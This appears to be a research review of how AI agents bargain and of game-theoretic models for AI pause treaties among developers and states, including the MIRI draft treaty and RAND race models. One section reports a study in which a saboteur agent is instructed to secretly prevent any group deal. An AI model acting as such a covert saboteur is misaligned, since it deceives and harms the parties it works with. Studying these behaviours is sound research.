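In some games, only the clash can be improved on. Without the option to concede, every other outcome of the game of chicken above totals 6, the highest total possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both agents write "insist". If they do, the agents avoid the real clash, earn 6 between them and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a real clash. Their incentives don't change, but they share the price the outsider paid whatever happens.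 If the outsider thinks each agent will insist one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or ⅔. The agents must not see the price before they play, they must make no other commitments before the sale, and the buyer must have no influence over them.

Safe improvements can also help someone who designs the rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares games that an outsider could choose for others to play, without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. A platform could use this reasoning to choose between negotiation procedures.

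The main objection is that the agents must still agree on which improvement to adopt. On the shared machine, adding 7 to everyone's payoff leaves some of the possible gain unused, and A may argue that it deserves most of the gain because its job produces the money. The agents then have to agree on how to divide this surplus, and if they fail, they return to their original dispute over machine time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Payments made improvements more frequent and larger, but tended to make choosing among them harder, because one agent's gain could then come out of the other's.

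The second behavioural assumption is also doubtful for some agents. Language models in *GT-HarmBench* mostly chose whichever option came first in simple coordination games, so relabelling a game might change how they play it.

### Bargaining with commitments

Safe improvements are one of many kinds of commitment that AI systems might make. In June 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* set out a general model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflicts involving AI. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource such as computing power or the goals of an AI system they will train together.

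Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. A program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Bargaining starts at time T, when each agent knows the other's program. The programs then either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their plans for failed talks.

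Most of the strategy happens before T, when each agent can do three things:

- commit to some limits on its program, for example by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles;
- open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to make commitments and prove them.

An agent might close a channel to protect itself. Suppose Bob thinks Alice will back down if he commits early to a high demand. If Alice cannot learn of the commitment, it cannot influence her, so Bob loses that reason to make it. But Bob may also close his channel, and each may then commit to a high demand without knowing that the other has done so.

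This is why the agents need not reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. In the model, agents commit at different times, with changing abilities and possibly mistaken beliefs. On the shared machine, A may commit to demanding 20 because it expects C to give way, while C commits to demanding 10 because it expects the same of A. Each choice makes sense given the agent's beliefs, and neither can be changed once the agents learn that those beliefs were wrong. But the two commitments are not an equilibrium, because if C will not give way, A would do better to demand 10 than to get nothing.

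Predictions that assume equilibrium may therefore understate the risk of conflict among agents that can commit early. Assuming equilibrium also does not determine the division, because well-known theorems show that agents with strong powers of commitment can support almost any division in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. It also covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out coalitions. With three agents, A and B could commit jointly before C does, and C might prepare best by finding a partner first.

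*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs can limit the losses from incompatible demands. Each program keeps its ordinary strategy but adds a "renegotiation" step. If the ordinary strategies would produce a wasteful outcome, this step replaces it with one that is at least as good for both agents. Programs can therefore still make tough demands without necessarily losing the whole gain when those demands conflict.

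### One rule or several

The simplest remedy is for the designers to agree on one rule before their agents meet. In the shared machine example, A and C each do better under the rule they like less than if the machine stands idle. Agreement is easiest early, when the designers don't yet know whether their agents will be in A's position or C's. Later, each designer can work out which rule favours their own agent, and they have to bargain over the rule as well.

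Two agents that both follow the Nash rule will still make incompatible demands if they disagree about what happens when talks fail or how much each outcome is worth. Stastny and colleagues note that separately trained agents may have different models of their situation, and that agents have reasons to hide their preferences. Agents that agree on a rule therefore also need a procedure for agreeing on the facts it uses.

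Accepting several rules requires less preparation and works with strangers, but it rewards the agents that accept the fewest. If A accepts both rules and C accepts only equal gains, the agents use equal gains. A could discourage this by accepting C's rule only about two thirds of the time, but if C's view is sincere, A and B each get only about 6⅔ on average. That is better than a guaranteed breakdown but worse for both than always using either rule.

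The case for a common rule gets stronger as the number of agents grows. If designers choose independently between two rules with equal probability, three agents all follow the same rule a quarter of the time, and ten agents do so about once in 500. Tolerance can prevent failures caused by mismatched rules only if some rule is acceptable to everyone, which is less likely to happen by chance when there are more agents. Even designers who prefer a tolerant system therefore have a reason to name one rule in advance that every agent will accept as a last resort.

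## How language-model agents bargain in groups

A language model can negotiate without a built-in bargaining rule. Its owner describes the situation in words, tells it whose interests to serve, and lets it decide what to offer and how to vote. Only experiments can show what results this produces, but the axioms can serve as standards for judging them. Researchers have mostly tested pairs of agents, although several recent experiments involve three or more.

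### Compromises that never reach a vote

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

The first study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 18 games with eight possible plans each. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan would have left all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran every game under majority rule and under unanimity, with two versions of the final round under each rule. In one version, the agents saw only which plans the others had proposed. In the other, they also saw the accompanying messages. The 12 conflict games therefore produced 24 final votes per rule.

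Under majority rule, the agents passed 15 of the 24 offers, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, they passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. In the six games where interests were aligned, the agents always adopted the plan that was best for all. Over all 18 games, the share of outcomes that harmed a group was 41.7 percentage points lower under unanimity, and the lowest payoff in the group was about 5 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

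Theory predicts the harm under majority rule, but the failures under unanimity are more surprising. If every representative must approve a plan, one that makes any group lose points will fail, so even a selfish proposer should offer the compromise. But the proposers put the compromise to a vote in only two of 24 cases, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers. Seeing the others' messages had no clear effect on how much the proposers conceded.

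Ali then returned to the recorded talks, but this time told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, reminded it of the votes required, and instructed it to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the proposer offered the compromise nine times with this help and once without it. Nobody voted on these offers, so Ali tested the idea again with real votes and a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

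Each new game had four plans. Before the offer, the representative whose group was at risk of a loss publicly requested one of the plans. The table shows one of these games.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

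Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only one also received the last column. In this game both copies offered the plan worth 77 to their own group, the second representative vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback.

In the final 60 games, the counts raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters made no mistakes in these games. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. In an earlier set of 60 games, the number of mutually beneficial agreements rose from 1 to 37, but only the copy with the counts saw the reminder.

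Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time. The model did much worse than that without the counts and about as well with them. Putting the other representative's request to a vote would have meant offering a mutual gain every time, because that representative requested one in all 60 games. The proposers didn't serve their own groups well either. The best plan they could get through a vote was the compromise that gave their own group more, and even with the counts they offered it in only 14 games. The people tested by Agranov and colleagues moved towards equal splits as games became more complex, but the Qwen proposers asked for too much.

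These results matter for systems that give one agent control of the draft. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates Flemish political parties negotiating a coalition agreement. A copy of the largest party's model, instructed to act as a neutral broker, drafts the agreement over four rounds and judges whether the consensus is balanced. With little extra work, a designer could limit the drafter's power by showing it which parties gain from each version, or by requiring a vote on any version that a party has formally requested.

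### Trading in groups of three

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have used a trading game in which three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. On each of nine turns, one player proposes to swap chips of one colour for chips of another. If both other players accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade.

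*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that revise their estimates of the other players' values after every response. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table gives the players' total gain across games with two to four colours, as a share of the largest total they could reach without anyone losing.

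| Players | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people 59 per cent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' proposals would have lost them money, and other copies of the same model readily accepted them. Because of these early concessions, agents later lacked the chips for better trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused, but the trades that went through were valuable.

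No group mixed the types, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4o bargained with a Bayesian agent. GPT-4o's generosity would probably benefit the other agent, so it could do worse in a mixed group even if the two types earn equal totals in separate groups.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied people trading in the three-colour style with AI assistants. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, each played three games, one with an adviser that suggested each move, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could make the move itself. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore them on any turn. When the model played as all three players in simulation, it captured 59.5 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 53.7 per cent for people without AI.

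Access to the delegate raised a group's result by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance after a correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Even so, more players chose the adviser for future games (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent).

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people weakened the AI's proposals when they kept control. Players changed 29 per cent of the adviser's proposals, usually towards smaller trades, and only 30.5 per cent of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But the adviser and delegate games had about the same number of accepted offers made with AI help, and these offers were about equally valuable. The games differed more in the trades people proposed by themselves, which created an average joint gain of 3.1 units in the delegate games and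 2.7 in the adviser games.

The delegates may have improved the market for everyone. People who made no AI proposals in the delegate games earned 21.6 per cent more than people in the games without AI. However, this difference was also not significant after correction, and better bargainers may have chosen to play unaided. The model also took more than ten seconds of each one-minute turn, which left less time to consider advice. The evidence for delegation in groups is therefore promising but weak.

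### Knowing the saboteur without reaching a deal

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents that met repeatedly and included a saboteur, which secretly aimed to prevent any deal. The agents negotiated a project with five issues, such as its budget and location, and four options for each issue. They took turns proposing complete deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four of the five votes. Each agent knew only its own scores and fallback.

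Every game had at least one deal that gave all four honest agents their fallbacks or better. Under the four-fifths rule, they could pass it without the saboteur, but only if all four voted for it.

In the main setting, two of the honest agents had instructions to hold out for more than their fallbacks. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and Sarker and colleagues ran ten such sequences for each condition. Groups agreed in 47 per cent of games when Gemini 2.5 Flash played all five roles, and in 41.5 per cent when Grok 4.1 Fast did.

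In other conditions, the agents rated each other's trustworthiness after every game and carried the ratings into later games. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. But the ratings alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model.

Explicit advice on how to use the ratings helped Grok most. In a second setting with only one hard bargainer, agreement among Grok agents rose from 45.5 per cent without ratings to as much as 68.5 per cent with ratings and advice. For Gemini, agreement rose by at most 16 points in that setting and did not rise significantly in the main one, although Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately. To separate the effect of better ratings from that of better use, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the ratings that earlier agents had formed without advice. In the second setting,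 adding the advice raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The earlier agents had therefore formed useful ratings but failed to act on them. Advice combined with constant or random ratings brought no clear gain.

The main obstacle was how honest agents voted. Without ratings, the hard bargainers rejected 72 per cent of acceptable proposals with Gemini and 81 per cent with Grok, partly because they were instructed to hold out. Some honest agents also rejected good deals because they expected the saboteur's vote to defeat them, although the deals could have passed without that vote.

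### Choosing partners and dividing work

Guo and colleagues tested coalition stability with six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which formed teams to answer questions. The structured prompt made stable groupings more common largely by making the agents more consistent. When an agent compared the same two teams repeatedly, it gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary prompt and 86 per cent with the structured one. In one run with the ordinary prompt, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team.

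This stability is limited because the agents share payoffs equally, so they choose partners but never bargain over payoffs. A grouping also counts as stable if every agent reports that it prefers to stay, even if an agent could join a better team.

Agents that run on small models can fail to agree on how to divide a fixed set of tasks. In Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly who would do each of five tasks, without knowing each other's costs. They succeeded in one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the failures to the strict format and the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they kept no transcripts to check this. The result is therefore poor evidence about stronger agents.

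In their auction with three bidders, the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. But the incentive to bid honestly does not guarantee that a language model will do so. The winning bidder bid its exact value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout and in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Equal splits and forgotten promises

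Experiments with two agents help explain some of these failures. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents drew on a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone. Each agent needed a different mix for its private projects. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could each find the best joint plan when working alone with full information, but pairs of agents often missed it.

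In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both agents ordered the same amount of a shared resource. About half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result, because the agents' needs differed. An equal split looks fair and requires little discussion, but the agents may not benefit equally from it.

Yao and colleagues then showed one pair of models each other's projects before they talked. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. But the agents left workable divisions that could have been better unchanged 47 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. In about 14 per cent of rounds, they still abandoned agreements they had just made. More information can correct a false idea of what others need, as the counts did for Ali's proposers, but agents must still revise poor plans and keep good ones. Larger groups have more needs to learn and more promises to track, and when all members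 draw on one stock, a single broken promise can harm everyone.

### Which axioms the outcomes satisfy

As models become more capable, they improve most clearly in individual rationality. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller for *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none.

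A high agreement rate in a group can hide deals that leave an agent worse off than its fallback. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline tests, GPT-5.4 Mini without step-by-step reasoning reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but the rate of deals in which an agent accepted less than its fallback was 67.8 per cent. Majority rule can also violate individual rationality, however capable the voters are, because an outvoted party cannot refuse the deal.

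Agents fail to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes in nearly every setting. The chip game provides strong evidence. No kind of player captured more than 80 per cent of the possible gain on average, and because green chips serve as money, an unused gain usually means that two players could still make a profitable trade.

The results also conflict with anonymity, because the division depended on who the parties were. When strong models from different companies played each other in Liang and Xu's study, switching which model was the seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Greater capability did not remove this effect, as Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gain when selling to the other companies' models.

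None of these experiments tested scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives or monotonicity, although the tests would be simple. To test scale invariance, a researcher could multiply one party's payoffs by ten and see whether the agreement changes. To test independence of irrelevant alternatives, a researcher could remove the plan that the losing group always vetoed in Ali's games. The Nash rule would never pick that plan, but the Qwen proposers offered it in 54 of 60 games when they had no counts. If more groups reached agreement without it, the outcome would depend on an option that should be irrelevant.

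The core also remains untested in settings where agents negotiate both whom to partner with and how to split the payoff. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* notes that coalition bargaining has no dominant set of tests. In its games, parties build an agreement through a series of binding deals between pairs, as professional negotiators often do. Researchers could use these games to test whether the order of deals changes the split, but the experiments so far have used planning and learning algorithms instead of language models.

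### Mixed groups of stronger models

None of the experiments with three or more parties used the strongest models available in late 2026. Some of the failures will probably diminish as models become more capable. Ali's display supplied a simple count that a stronger model could work out, and the strongest models in Liang and Xu's study had already stopped accepting losing contracts. Better reasoning is unlikely to prevent harm under majority rule, though, because excluding one party may serve the proposer's own side well, and stronger agents may do this more reliably.

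Results from groups of identical copies also don't reliably predict how mixed groups behave, and mixing models can help or hurt. In Yao and colleagues' most competitive games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the best joint reward, while pairs of copies earned 63.7 and 68.2 per cent. In Guo and colleagues' tests with the structured prompt, mixed groups answered more questions correctly than single-model groups but were less stable than all-GPT-4 or all-Claude groups. Sarker and colleagues changed only the saboteur's model. In their setting with two hard bargainers, honest Grok agents with ratings and advice reached agreement in 58.5 per cent of games against a Gemini saboteur and 53.5 per cent against a Grok one. None of these studies gave the agents different fairness rules, which would add another source of conflict.

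Ali's fixed menu made bargaining easier by listing compromises that agents in open talks would have to find, but harder by ruling out payments between groups. In the game in the table, the vetoed plan had the largest total, 181 points compared with 169 for the requested plan. If the proposer's group could have given 25 of its 77 points to the second group, the payoffs would have been 52, 58 and 71, and every group would have done at least as well as under the requested plan. A capable agent in open talks might therefore have turned the vetoed plan into an agreement.

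## Agreements among AI developers and states

Ali gave each agent a list of plans, with the payoffs from each and the fallback if the vote failed. Companies or governments negotiating limits on AI have no such list and disagree about much of what it would contain.

| Input to the theory | In a pact to slow AI development | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies, governments or both | Disputed |
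| What they divide | Training limits, computing power, market access, the cost of monitoring | The items are clear, their values are not |
| Disagreement point | A race, a smaller pact or mutual sabotage | Disputed |
| Preferences | How each party weighs winning against catastrophe | Private, and parties can gain by lying |
| Verification | Chip records, inspections, whistleblowers | Workable for large data centres, doubtful for secret research |

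The result depends on who counts as a party. If every signatory counts equally, a country with five signing companies has more weight than a country with one, just as an owner gains under the Nash rule by entering copies of an agent.

The most important benefit of such a pact is a lower risk of catastrophe, which is not on the list of things to divide because nobody can divide it. When A uses an hour of machine time, B and C cannot use it, but lower risk benefits everyone, including parties that did nothing to reduce it. Economists call this a spillover, and they call it free-riding when a party benefits without contributing.

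### A pause among three developers

Suppose that slowing down costs a developer 4 and gives each of three developers, itself included, a benefit of 3.

| Developers that slow down | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −1 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 6 |
| Three | 5 | – |

If all three slow down, each gets 5. If C leaves the pact and A and B continue without it, C gets 6 and they get 2 each. A and B could threaten to quit as well, which would leave all three with 0, but C has no reason to believe them because they would do better by continuing. The same is true if A or B leaves, so the pact of three is unstable.

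A pact of two is stable. If B left, A would lose 1 by slowing down alone and so would quit too, leaving B with 0 instead of 2. C has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 5. The total payoff is 10, compared with 15 if all three slowed down, and the developers still have to settle who stays out. Each would rather be the outsider with 6 than a member with 2, so each has a reason to commit early to staying out. If all three do so, nobody slows down.

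Payments don't solve the problem. A and B could pay C slightly more than 1 to join, but they would then have about 4½ each, and A could get 6 by leaving. All three will stay in the pact only if each gets at least 6, which requires 18 in total, and only 15 is available.

The bargaining rules need a disagreement point, which here depends on who refuses. If any refusal means that nobody slows down, the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0), and every rule that treats the developers alike gives 5 each. If A and B would still slow down without C, it is (2, 2, 6). If the developers can pay each other, the Nash rule then gives (3⅔, 3⅔, 7⅔), and C gets the most because the others' slowdown would protect it even if it refused. If the disagreement point instead gives each developer what it would get as the only one to refuse, it is (6, 6, 6), and no agreement can give all three that much. The core has the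 same problem, since what a coalition can earn depends on what the outsiders do.

Using the Nash rule to divide the burdens of a pause is an inference from the theory. Researchers have applied axiomatic rules to related problems. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) uses bargaining solutions to share the profit from general-purpose AI models, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the Nash rule to a bargain between humans and an AI. Work on agreements among developers or states mostly examines whether the parties would comply, rather than how to divide the burdens fairly.

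### Lessons from environmental treaties

Economists faced the same problem in the early 1990s when they studied treaties on pollution. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so the economists looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett found in 1994 that such treaties tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

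The example has the same property. With ten developers and the same numbers, each would get 26 if all slowed down. But a member of any pact larger than two gains 1 by leaving, because it saves a cost of 4 and loses a benefit of 3, so the stable pact still has only two members. With three developers and a benefit of 1½ instead of 3, two developers that slowed down without the third would lose 1 each, so the pact would collapse if anyone left. Full membership is therefore stable, but it gives each developer only ½.

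A penalty of more than 1 for leaving would make the original pact of three stable, but only if the remaining members are willing to impose it. If punishing C would leave them worse off, C can ignore the threat. A benefit worth more than 1 that only members receive would also make the pact stable, and is often easier to deliver. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members.

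The Montreal Protocol also had an entry threshold. It took effect only after at least 11 parties, representing two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. If the developers' pact takes effect only when all three sign, C gets 0 instead of 6 by refusing, so it signs. Everyone then has a veto, which makes the negotiation one of pure bargaining. But if C refuses anyway, A and B would still gain from a pact of their own, so the threshold works only if they can't easily drop it. It must also end the pact if someone withdraws later.

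In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that when some countries leave an agreement, the remaining ones stop cooperating and act separately. Under that assumption, C gets 0 by leaving alone, and two developers that leave together get 2 each, so equal shares of 5 are stable. This result depends on whether the remaining developers would really stop cooperating.

A pact among three AI developers to slow down can be stable without penalties if partial restraint is useless. Suppose developers A, B and C each lose 4 by slowing down and gain 9 only if all three do so. Each gets 5 when everyone is in the pact. If C leaves, A and B would lose 4 each by continuing, so they quit too and C gets 0. C therefore does better by staying.

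Whether a developer can leave an agreement and free-ride on the remaining members depends on how the danger arises. It can if each developer that races adds some risk of accidents or misuse, because the remaining members still gain by continuing to cooperate. If one reckless project is enough to cause the whole catastrophe, a developer that leaves destroys the benefit for itself too.

Payments also work better in the second case. Suppose C doubts the danger and values universal restraint at only 3, so that it would lose 1 by slowing down, while A and B still gain 5 each. The Nash rule with payments gives each developer a net gain of 3, so A and B each pay C 2. C therefore has a reason to sound sceptical even if it is not. If C actually values restraint at 9, the same payments give it a net gain of 9 and leave A and B with 3 each.

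### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

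The treaty limits the number of calculations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. By the proposal's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Because better algorithms can produce stronger models with the same computation, the treaty also bans some research.

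Verification relies on frontier training's need for thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, then move them into monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory. Banned research is harder to check for, but interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help to uncover it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists reasons to doubt any verification of AI limits, including that people can copy and modify model weights, that they can run training covertly, and that they may not recognise a dangerous capability until someone has built it.

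The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council with power over the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, so that the treaty can adapt quickly without delays from many vetoes, but other states would have to accept terms they did not set. The same training limit would also require greater sacrifices from some parties than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, burdening industry, risking leaks of secrets and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. An axiomatic rule could help decide who should receive compensation, if the parties could agree on how to measure these sacrifices.

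Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

In a post on states that refuse to join an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team grants that the most cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Researchers could move abroad, members could hide projects in non-member states, and companies outside the agreement could undercut those that bear compliance costs. Each non-member also makes monitoring more expensive, which discourages small countries from joining early, when few members share that cost.

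The proposed answer combines the remedies from environmental treaties with force:

- Members get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer members get help with costs.
- Non-members lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members ban imports of their AI services.
- Any state that moves towards superintelligence, member or not, faces sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, then seizure or destruction of its hardware.
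- A member that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the threat of force still applies afterwards.

In the three-developer example, the last two measures aim to reduce the 6 that a developer would get by leaving. The chip controls could work because few companies can make the necessary equipment. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the processors. The controls are much weaker against the United States or China, which would enter the treaty with large stocks of chips, so the treaty's penalties are most credible against the countries that could do the least damage. The team notes that members may abandon the treaty and join the race if they are unsure whether they can stop a rival's project.

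MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the members to wartime allies. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany despite their hostility to each other because each feared Germany more. The comparison explains why rivals might make large sacrifices to cooperate. But everyone could see a German invasion, whereas governments disagree about the danger of superintelligence. *The Coalition* describes a scenario in which one of the two leading powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has only enough doubt to hesitate.

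### Would the two leading powers keep it?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a simple model of this choice. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

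With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50, although they would prefer 60 each. If c is 20, each country does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

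An agreement can move the countries from one case to the other without changing anyone's view of the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a country's chance of winning. In the example, suppose monitoring lets the other country respond quickly enough to raise x from 0.3 to 0.45. The advantage from defecting then falls from 16 to 4, and restraint is stable even if c is only 10.

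Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10 and each country must stick to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a given round, restraint is stable only if it earns at least about 0.7 more income per round before then than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn at least 6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as it gets close.

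*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with different payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If someone does, the winner loses control of it with probability q, and everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gains as much as the loser loses. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 9q, which is negative if q is above 10 per cent. Each side then prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

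The post concludes that such a treaty would, strictly speaking, need no enforcement, because neither side would want to break it. The hard part is assuring each side that the other will not build, since a side that expects its rival to build does better to race too. The threshold also depends on what leaders want. A reply points out that they might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1, q would have to exceed 25 per cent. Each side also acts on its own estimate of q. With the original payoffs, a government that puts q at 5 per cent would expect to gain 0.5 by building alone, even if its rival is certain of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also looks for the levels of cost at which pausing or racing serves a state's own interest.

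RAND's more recent model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), predicts worse outcomes without a deal. It starts from a one-shot game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but both sides choose to sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each worsen the outcome. Cooperation on non-proliferation becomes possible only when the model adds existential and other shared risks that build up over time. Repeated play helps cooperation under some conditions in the earlier RAND model but harms it in Root's, so a long relationship may not sustain an agreement.

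If Root is right, the disagreement point is mutual sabotage. Any agreement then brings a larger gain, but bargaining rules that measure gains from that point give a larger share to the side better at sabotage. MIRI's proposal keeps the threat of sabotage as a last resort. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

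A pact can also end because monitoring becomes too costly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that might advance in secret. Cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused, so the other side has less time to respond. In one illustrative example, the pause can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The mechanism is a reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as the size of training runs.

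All these game models have two players, so they can't represent a stable pact that excludes a third party. In the RAND model and the stag hunt, one reckless country is enough to create the full danger. If that is right, a third country that races would ruin the pact for everyone, itself included, and the main obstacles to a wider agreement would be mistrust and disagreement about the risk. If restraint by only some countries still reduced the danger, the main obstacle would be free-riding.

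### Agreeing before the systems bargain

Developers could also make an agreement that requires less sacrifice than a pause. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers should coordinate on how their systems will bargain with each other. Even well-aligned and highly intelligent systems could clash over what is fair or which threats are real. Torges compares them to the American and Soviet governments in the Cuban missile crisis, which came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe.

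Torges argues against leaving the choice of a bargaining rule to the AI systems, even though they may be better negotiators than people, because they would need another rule to agree on the first, and so on without end. Present-day developers are better placed to choose because they don't yet know which rule will favour their own systems.

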